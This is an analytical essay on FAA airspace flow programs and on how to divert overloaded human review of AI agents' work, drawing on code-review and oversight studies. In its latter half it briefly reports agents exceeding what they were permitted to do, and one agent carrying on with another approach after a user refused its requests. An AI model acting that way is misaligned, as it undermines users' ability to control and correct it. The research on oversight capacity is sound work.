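*Reducing Flight Delays Through Better Traffic Management* cites work on a weather index and on measuring passengers' delays, which suggests that the team adjusted for the weather and put a value on passengers' time. A typical weather index counts the grid squares with storms along each direct route between major airports in a given hour, then multiplies that count by the number of flights scheduled on the route. A route with 12 flights and three stormy squares scores 36 for that hour, and the day's score is the sum over all routes and hours.

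Suppose bad-weather days one summer averaged 100 points on a storm severity index and 50,000 minutes of delay, then 80 points and 36,400 minutes the next summer, after a new program began. Average daily delay fell by 27%, but delay per point fell by only 9%, from 500 minutes to 455. Milder storms accounted for the rest of the drop.

Even the 9% may be too high. Delay usually grows faster than the weather worsens, because flights that can't get through in one hour join the queue for the next. A milder summer would therefore have less delay per point even without a new program.

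The choice of days can also bias the comparison. Managers start programs based on forecasts, so storms stay small on some program days. If analysts choose the earlier year's bad days by the storms that actually occurred, the program days will look better even if the program had no effect.

Changes in airline schedules can distort the comparison in either direction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the share of flights arriving at least 15 minutes late, cancelled or diverted fell by six percentage points from 2007 to 2009. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2010) attributes the drop mainly to airlines scheduling fewer flights in the economic downturn. A before-and-after comparison of those years could easily overstate the benefit of traffic management. Conversely, heavy congestion could have hidden a real benefit in 2007, the second-worst year on record for delays.

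Annual FAA totals don't isolate the effect of airspace flow programs, because bad weather can increase both the number of programs and delays. According to the FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers*, managers ran an average of 140 programs a year in fiscal 2017–2019 and 186 in fiscal 2024, while departure delays at 30 major airports fell by 39% between those periods. From fiscal 2023 to 2024, however, the number of programs rose by 5% and delays rose by 13%.

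Cancellations further complicate the count because the GAO's measure includes cancelled flights, while the FAA's official delay total includes only flights that air traffic control held for 15 minutes or more. Suppose ten flights each face an hour's delay, a total of 600 minutes. If the airline cancels four and uses their slots to cut the other six delays to 30 minutes each, the total falls to 180 minutes, even though the passengers on the four cancelled flights haven't left.

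The FAA says airlines have cancelled more flights since the government limited how long they could keep passengers waiting on the tarmac, and that these cancellations have reduced recorded delays. But in fiscal 2024, cancellations at the 30 airports fell by 23%, so some of that year's extra delays may have been on flights that airlines would have cancelled the year before.

The program's own records can also undercount traffic. If a controller assigns an aircraft an altitude below the program's floor, the software may drop it from the count even though it crosses the boundary at a higher altitude. In a program over the Jacksonville center on 13 January 2022, Flight Schedule Monitor recorded 653 crossings, but the FAA later put the actual number at 929. An analyst who relied on the software's count would have missed 30% of the traffic and concluded that the program was holding back far too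 many flights.

Analysts also have to decide what managers would have done without an airspace flow program. Before 2006 they would have run ground delay programs at several airports, so a fair comparison uses those programs rather than unrestricted traffic. The FAA kept using some airport programs alongside the new ones in 2007, so a study that assumed the new programs had fully replaced them would overstate the saving.

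Simulations can replay the same day under different traffic management, which removes differences in weather from the comparison. In *An Estimation of the Benefits of Air Traffic Flow Management* (2008), DeArmon, Hoffman and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the FAA, compared the existing system with a hypothetical one that had no traffic flow management. Their comparison covered busy airports as well as storms, so it addressed a much broader question than the value of airspace flow programs. The result of any such simulation depends on how it assumes airlines behave. If simulated airlines keep sending flights toward blocked airspace when real airlines would cancel some, the simulation will overstate the benefit of traffic management.

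### The $2.8 billion projection

Sud and colleagues evaluated a program that their own organizations had built. Three of the seven worked for the FAA, and the other four for Metron Aviation and the government's Volpe Center, which helped develop it. Their claim that the programs were worth the money is still fairly safe, though the exact size of the benefit is much less certain. The estimated benefit was about 38 times the cost of development, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, the benefit would still exceed that cost.

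They also projected a benefit of about $2.8 billion over ten years, based on wider use and new applications. That is $280 million a year, about three times the average for the first two years. At $4.4 million a day, the FAA would have needed to run programs on about 63 days a year to reach that.

In the summer of 2006 there were nearly two programs for each day of use. At that ratio, the 140 programs a year in fiscal 2017–2019 would have covered about 74 days a year. But there is little reason to think that each of these later days saved as much as the early ones did. Most of the early programs dealt with major storms affecting the Northeast, while many later ones managed heavy traffic in Florida. The drop in flights after 2007 also left less congestion to relieve.

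No published study appears to have checked the projection against what happened, and no independent estimate of the money saved in 2006 and 2007 seems to exist. Robinson and colleagues, who were outside the FAA, examined how managers set the rates in 2007 but did not calculate savings.

Some benefits are hard to express as minutes saved. A delay is easier on passengers and crews when they know how long it will last. Southwest Airlines reported that the early programs reduced the number of flights held at the gate with no departure time, and the taxiway congestion when the FAA released them.

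### Which flights wait

Suppose 60 flights an hour are scheduled to cross a line of storms, including 20 bound for Newark. Newark also receives 20 flights an hour from other directions. If the storms leave room for only 45 crossings an hour, an airspace flow program moves 15 of the 60 flights to a later hour. A ground delay program at Newark would have to hold 30 of the airport's 40 arrivals to remove the same 15 flights from the line, because only half of Newark's arrivals cross it. The airspace flow program, the newer method, therefore greatly reduces the delay for Newark's passengers and shifts part of it to people flying to places such as Hartford.

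This advantage shrinks when Newark has its own program too. The airport's program then sets the delay for Newark-bound flights, which may wait much longer than others crossing the same airspace. The FAA's 2023 guidebook says of this combination, "Delay equitability is not a consideration."

Distance also affects which flights are delayed. The flights exempt from delay tend to be long ones. With three hours' notice, a flight from Los Angeles to New York may already have left, while one from Chicago is still at the gate. If 20 of the 60 flights are already in the air or exempt, the other 40 share 25 places, so 15 of them, or 38%, move to a later hour. If the program could delay every flight, 25% would move.

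Earlier notice spreads the delay more evenly. The FAA says five to six hours' notice is especially important for Northeast programs because it allows them to include departures from the West Coast. But forecasts are less reliable that far ahead, so more of those long flights may wait for storms that never block their route.

### Airlines and private operators

An airline with 30 flights in a program can give its best slots to the flights with the most connecting passengers, but a private operator with one flight has nothing to swap. Private operators also tend to file flight plans later, so their flights more often count as pop-ups, which may have limited or no swap rights.

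Swap rights can depend on how the FAA arranges its programs. Suppose a rocket launch will close the routes off Florida in the afternoon and force flights inland, where a program is already running. Flights that switch from unrestricted offshore routes count as pop-ups and lose their swap rights. If the FAA has also started a program on the offshore routes, the flights move between programs and keep their swap rights. The FAA therefore advises managers to start the offshore program early, even if the weather there is clear.

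After the programs' first summer, NBAA's Jo Damato said that unscheduled flights might have had longer delays than before, although these "should have been equitable with the rest of the delayed traffic." *Airspace flow program passes test* (Thurber, 2006) reports that she wanted the FAA to raise the programs' floors and lower their ceilings so business aircraft could fly under or over them. The FAA largely rejected this in the Northeast. Its programs there still run from 12,000 to 60,000 feet, because controllers need the lower altitudes for escape routes and can't safely fit aircraft descending from above into the flow toward the region's airports. Several Florida programs start at 20,000 feet or higher and end below 50,000, so some business aircraft may be able to avoid them.

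Airlines, in turn, complain about private operators. In a letter reproduced in AVweb's *Airlines Blame GA For Holiday Flight Delays*, their trade association, Airlines for America, blamed delays and cancellations over one holiday period on business and private flights as well as a shortage of controllers. It said the Miami center had projected its third-busiest day in more than 30 years. From the airlines' point of view, they publish schedules months ahead and then wait behind flights that nobody expected.

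For Dallas Love Field and for Providenciales in the Turks and Caicos Islands, the FAA has tried running paired programs, one for scheduled flights and one for unscheduled ones, with the airport's capacity divided according to past use. If an airport can accept 40 flights an hour and 30% of its traffic is usually unscheduled, private operators get 12 places and airlines get 28. If 20 private flights turn up, the extra eight delay other private flights but not the airlines. The drawback is that private operators get only their historical share even if demand for their flights has grown.

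Private operators have some advantages of their own. NBAA (2026) suggests that they consider a nearby airport when they face a volume delay at a Florida airport, which an airline with connecting passengers can rarely do. Aircraft with the right equipment can also file deepwater routes off the East Coast to avoid programs over Jacksonville. According to NBAA, the FAA won't assign these routes, so pilots have to ask for them.

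### Where and why the FAA uses them now

In fiscal 2024, which ended that September, 145 of the 186 programs (78%) affected the Jacksonville and Miami centers in Florida, although the FAA had designed the programs for the Northeast. The Denver center had the largest increase since before the pandemic. The FAA does not appear to have published a later annual count.

There were few airspace flow programs that year compared with the 765 ground delay programs and 1,439 ground stops at major airports. But according to the FAA's 2023 guidebook, airspace flow programs typically affect more flights and generate more minutes of delay than any other initiative.

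Florida's shape funnels north–south traffic into a narrow stretch of airspace, which the FAA sometimes has to restrict for storms, military exercises or rocket launches. FAA briefing slides (2026) list 53 launch attempts nationwide in 2019 and 324 in 2025. Crews called off 119 of the 2025 attempts, and many of those would have needed the airspace again on another day.

Traffic alone can also fill Jacksonville's sectors. NBAA (2024) reported that those from 35,000 feet upward were routinely at or above their maximum volume, so the center planned to keep some flights lower. The FAA uses one group of Jacksonville programs mainly on busy days with clear weather, and a Miami program mainly for winter and holiday traffic to the Caribbean. It has run others for ski season, the Super Bowl and Formula 1 races.

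These programs mostly apply to southbound flights. The FAA seldom runs them northbound from Florida, partly because private flights have inconsistent schedules and it would have to enforce departure times at many airports. Miami's controllers use miles-in-trail restrictions instead. But a business jet captain told NBAA (2025) that the restrictions "work both ways." He may have meant flights from Florida that fall under a Northeast program.

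A shortage of controllers is also an official reason to run an airspace flow program. The FAA's guidebook gives the example of a program for the facility that handles flights around Atlanta. Jacksonville has had shortages too, and FLYING's *FAA To Increase ATC Staffing To Combat Florida Congestion* reported that the FAA planned to add staff there after meeting the airlines. The guidebook mentions equipment outages only as events that may leave too little time for normal planning.

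The FAA names weather and traffic volume as the main reasons for programs in fiscal 2024, but its annual figures do not show how many programs each cause accounts for. A program can also have several causes at once, such as when a center has too few controllers to handle the flights that a storm has pushed into its sectors.

There appears to be no public total for 2025 or 2026, but the pressures behind the Florida programs have continued. According to the FAA (2026), 2025 was its busiest year in more than 15 years, with over 17 million flights. Six of the ten busiest days came between late June and late August, during thunderstorm season.

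Delays from air traffic control causes other than weather rose by 143% between 2015 and 2025, while scheduled passenger flights rose by only 4.9%, according to the airline association IATA's *US ATC-Caused Delays Outpaced Traffic Growth* (2026). The delay figures combine all of these causes, so they don't show how much of the increase came through airspace flow programs.

When the controller shortage became acute during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, the FAA went beyond delaying flights and issued an order, effective 7 November, that reduced or temporarily prohibited some operations (FAA, 2025). An airspace flow program can move flights to a quieter hour, but that helps little if a center will be short of controllers all day.

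## Diverting work from overloaded human reviewers of AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task, such as writing a program or organizing files, with little supervision. Agents can produce code, documents and requests for permission faster than human reviewers can check them. One possible response, similar to the FAA's reroutes, is to send the excess somewhere that everyone involved has agreed on beforehand.

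### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

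The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
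| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, people wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

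Careful review also became slower. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took at least 114 hours from first draft to merge. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase. For all merged pull requests, the figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because fewer went through full human review. He and colleagues concluded that the company had kept pace by routing work around human reviewers instead of reviewing faster.

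The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that authors merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes declined slightly. After merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They therefore seem to have been more active in general rather than occupied with repairing mistakes.

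This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate means less once software approves some changes automatically, and a count of reversals leaves out faults nobody has noticed yet. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where AI helped most, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

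### Survey answers and approval prompts

Developers at a much larger company describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, followed by a survey of 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up now and 22% found it easier. While 47% said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often, 19% said this happened less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common according to 40% and less common according to 26%. These figures reflect developers' impressions, and only 9% of the people invited took part.

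There is less data on documents. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle, but it gives no count.

An agent may ask its user for approval before it deletes a file or runs a command. These requests differ from other review work because each takes seconds and there may be hundreds in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering so many prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

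People who do answer the prompts often approve things they shouldn't. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, depending on the permission system. Asking a tired reviewer about more actions may therefore make the system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues.

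### Sectors, storms and playbooks as a model

Two works from 2026 connect air traffic control with the supervision of AI. In *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model*, an opinion piece, the consultant Schwab (2026) likens a developer running three agents to a controller watching three radar screens. He recommends supervising high-risk work in pairs for about two hours a day, without interruptions and with written handover notes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example of human oversight, in which supervisors keep traffic evenly spread across sectors. Neither work applies flow programs or playbook reroutes to the review of agents' work. The comparison below is therefore an argument that nobody appears to have tested.

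| Air traffic | Review of agents' work |
|---|---|
| Sector and its controllers | Reviewer or review team |
| Flight | Code change, document or request for approval |
| Storm | Loss of review capacity, such as the absence of a team's only security specialist |
| Playbook route | Alternative agreed before the overload |
| Command Center | Someone who can see every team's queue and move work between teams |

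At the company that He and colleagues studied, the overload came from work growing faster than the number of reviewers, rather than from a drop in their number. This is closer to heavy traffic over Florida on a clear day than to a storm, which reduces the airspace's capacity.

A playbook for reviewers could list several kinds of alternative, of which sending work to another qualified reviewer is the most like a reroute. Research cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) found that people with more experience of a part of a program are much less likely to miss defects in it, so the playbook would have to name substitutes who know the code. The substitutes would also have to agree in advance, as en route centers do. Centers have to accept diverted flights, but a developer whose performance review counts merged pull requests has little reason to take on another team's work. About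 a quarter of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed had used or seen a standard system for routing changes to reviewers, and 12% put it among the two most helpful measures.

The most popular measure, with 27%, was to expect authors to check their own work by hand or with an AI tool before submitting it. Automated checks can catch simple faults before a person spends time on them, but they are a poor substitute for human review. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

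Trials with scientific papers had similar results. At the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, 54% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% said the reviews missed points a person would probably have caught, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected because their criticisms can overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two people.

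Some work can wait for a later review slot. A finished code change can wait more easily than an aircraft in the air, which burns fuel, but other changes keep arriving in the meantime. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described having several interdependent changes open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do.

An organization can also redesign a task so that it needs less review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that few rejected AI-written changes on principle. They were more willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change and do the author's testing.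 A size limit would be an easy place to start. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% of developers saw oversized changes more often than before, but only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocked them.

Redesigning approval prompts means deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to the user. The system sorts actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage they could do. Microsoft has also argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

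However, writing rules beforehand doesn't guarantee that they are good. In the permission experiment, a system based on policies that users wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than one using ordinary human approval. That result comes from an early sample with only 16 people in the policy group. A policy that one user writes alone also doesn't get the checking that centers give an FAA play.

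Slowing the agents would also reduce the load, much as an airspace flow program slows traffic. It may be the only option when every reviewer is busy.

### Two teams with room for 40 items

Suppose Team A and Team B can each review 20 items an hour, but Team A receives 26 and Team B receives 14. Together they have capacity for 40 items an hour and receive 40, so a manager who only counts items would expect no backlog.

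But Team B doesn't know Team A's part of the program, so Team A's items take it 1.5 times as long as its own. Its six free places therefore hold only four of Team A's items (4 × 1.5 = 6), and the other two have to wait.

| Items sent to Team B | Team B's load | Items left waiting at Team A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 23 | 0 |

Sending all six clears Team A's queue but raises Team B's to 23, three above its limit. This shifts the overload to Team B, just as detours around a storm can overload the sectors next to it.

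The manager can do better by choosing which items to send. Team B has time for five items if they resemble its own work and take only 1.2 times as long, but only three if they take twice as long. The manager can also combine alternatives. If automated tests return two of Team A's 26 items to their authors, only four are left over, and Team B can take them all.

Handing over work also takes time. Team A spends three minutes on each review. If it needs 45 seconds to explain each item it hands over, four handovers take as long as one review, so the team completes one fewer review and three items wait instead of two. A controller who reroutes an aircraft by radio has the same problem.

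Waiting helps only if a quieter period follows. If the backlog grows by two items an hour, 16 are waiting after an eight-hour day. If Team A then receives 18 items an hour instead of 26, it needs another eight hours to clear the backlog.

### Research on experts with limited time

Computer scientists study similar choices under the name "learning to defer", in which software decides whether to use an AI's answer or pass the case to a person. Some recent work adds a limit on how many cases each person can take.

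Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, treat people and AI models alike as agents with different strengths, each with a fixed share of the work. They show that the best rule gives each case to the agent with the highest score, where:

score = expected accuracy − price of that agent's time

The price, which economists call a shadow price, is higher for an agent in greater demand. Suppose a specialist has time for only one of two cases. The specialist would judge the first correctly with 95% probability and the second with 90%, while a generalist would manage 90% and 60%. Subtracting a price of 20 percentage points for the specialist's time gives the specialist scores of 75 on the first case and 70 on the second, compared with the generalist's 90 and 60. The generalist therefore takes the first case, although the specialist would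 be slightly better at it, and the specialist takes the second, where the difference is large. On average they get 1.8 of the two cases right, compared with 1.55 if they swapped.

In practice, the agents' accuracies and the penalties for assigning cases to them are unknown at the start, so the software estimates both as it goes. It raises an agent's penalty whenever that agent gets more than its share of cases. Wu and colleagues tested this on several datasets, including one in which a person and an image-recognition program classified noisy photographs. Assigning cases by expected accuracy produced fewer errors than assigning them at random in the same proportions.

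The rule would help a manager choose which of Team A's items to send to Team B, but the tests were much simpler than code review. The software received immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, while a code reviewer may not learn this for months. The limits also apply to each agent's long-run share of cases, so a person meant to take 10% could still get far too many in one hour.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deal with the queue directly. In their model, an AI answers each question and gives a confidence level. The software either releases the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts. It should choose the experts when:

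cost of an error × probability that the AI is wrong > cost of adding a question to the queue

The right-hand side includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that the question causes for others, so it increases with the backlog. In a simple version, experts finish one question per round with probability *μ* and otherwise finish none. If each waiting question adds 1 unit of delay per round, clearing a queue of *b* questions produces an average total delay of *b*(*b* + 1)/(2*μ*). When *μ* is 0.5, the first question adds 2 units to this total and the fifth adds 10.

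Suppose an error costs $100. When the queue is short and adding a question costs $10, the experts should see every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. When the queue is long and adding a question costs $40, they should see only those with more than a 40% chance. An answer with a 25% chance of being wrong then goes to an expert when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long.

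In tests with mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts couldn't clear each question before the next arrived, and none when they could. Saketos and colleagues also dealt with a problem in any system of selective review. The software gets evidence of the AI's accuracy only from the questions that experts check. If it wrongly classes a certain kind of answer as reliable and stops sending those answers for review, it gets no further evidence to correct the mistake. Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy until it has enough evidence, and sends more questions to the experts at first.

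The model assumes that experts are always right, however long they have been working. It also has only one queue, so it can't send a question to a less busy team. According to Saketos and colleagues, Alves and colleagues (2024) came closer to doing this by dividing cases among several experts with individual workload limits, but relied on error rates estimated beforehand. None of these methods accounts for reviewers becoming careless under pressure.

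### Where the comparison breaks down

Letting agents' work skip human review differs from rerouting a flight, because a rerouted flight still has a controller in every sector it crosses. The company in He and colleagues' study let work skip review when it began approving some changes automatically, and Saketos and colleagues' model does so whenever a long queue leads it to release a doubtful answer. Skipping review may be reasonable for a small change that is easy to undo. He and colleagues advise organizations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer see. But if a manager counts these items as diverted, the figures will understate how much of the agents' work nobody has checked.

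Flights are also much easier to count in advance than an agent's tasks, which vary far more in the attention they need. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of pull requests understates the growth in work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can also start other agents, and that the speed and scale of their interactions make them hard for a person to follow. Holding a flight on the ground doesn't add another flight, but refusing an agent's request may create more work. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach.

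Storms usually pass within hours, and some of the airspace around them stays open. The shortage of reviewers at He and colleagues' company lasted for months and affected the whole organization. Diverting reviews to another team works only if that team has spare time. The company's careful reviews never returned to their earlier speed, so moving work to a later slot would probably have lengthened the queue.

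The most serious difference is that an overloaded reviewer may look efficient. When too many aircraft head for a sector, some visibly have to circle or divert. A reviewer with too much to read can still approve everything on time, and the only sign of overload may be an error found months later. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agent developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and output, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

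This makes it hard to know a team's capacity. Team A's 20 items an hour might be the number it can review properly, or the number it approved last month, when it was already skimming. If the manager uses the second figure, both teams can stay within their limits and still miss errors, just as a program rate set too high lets through more flights than controllers can comfortably handle. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Schwab suggests measuring how many of the approved changes a supervisor can clearly explain, which would at least distinguish a team that reads the changes from one that approves them without reading.
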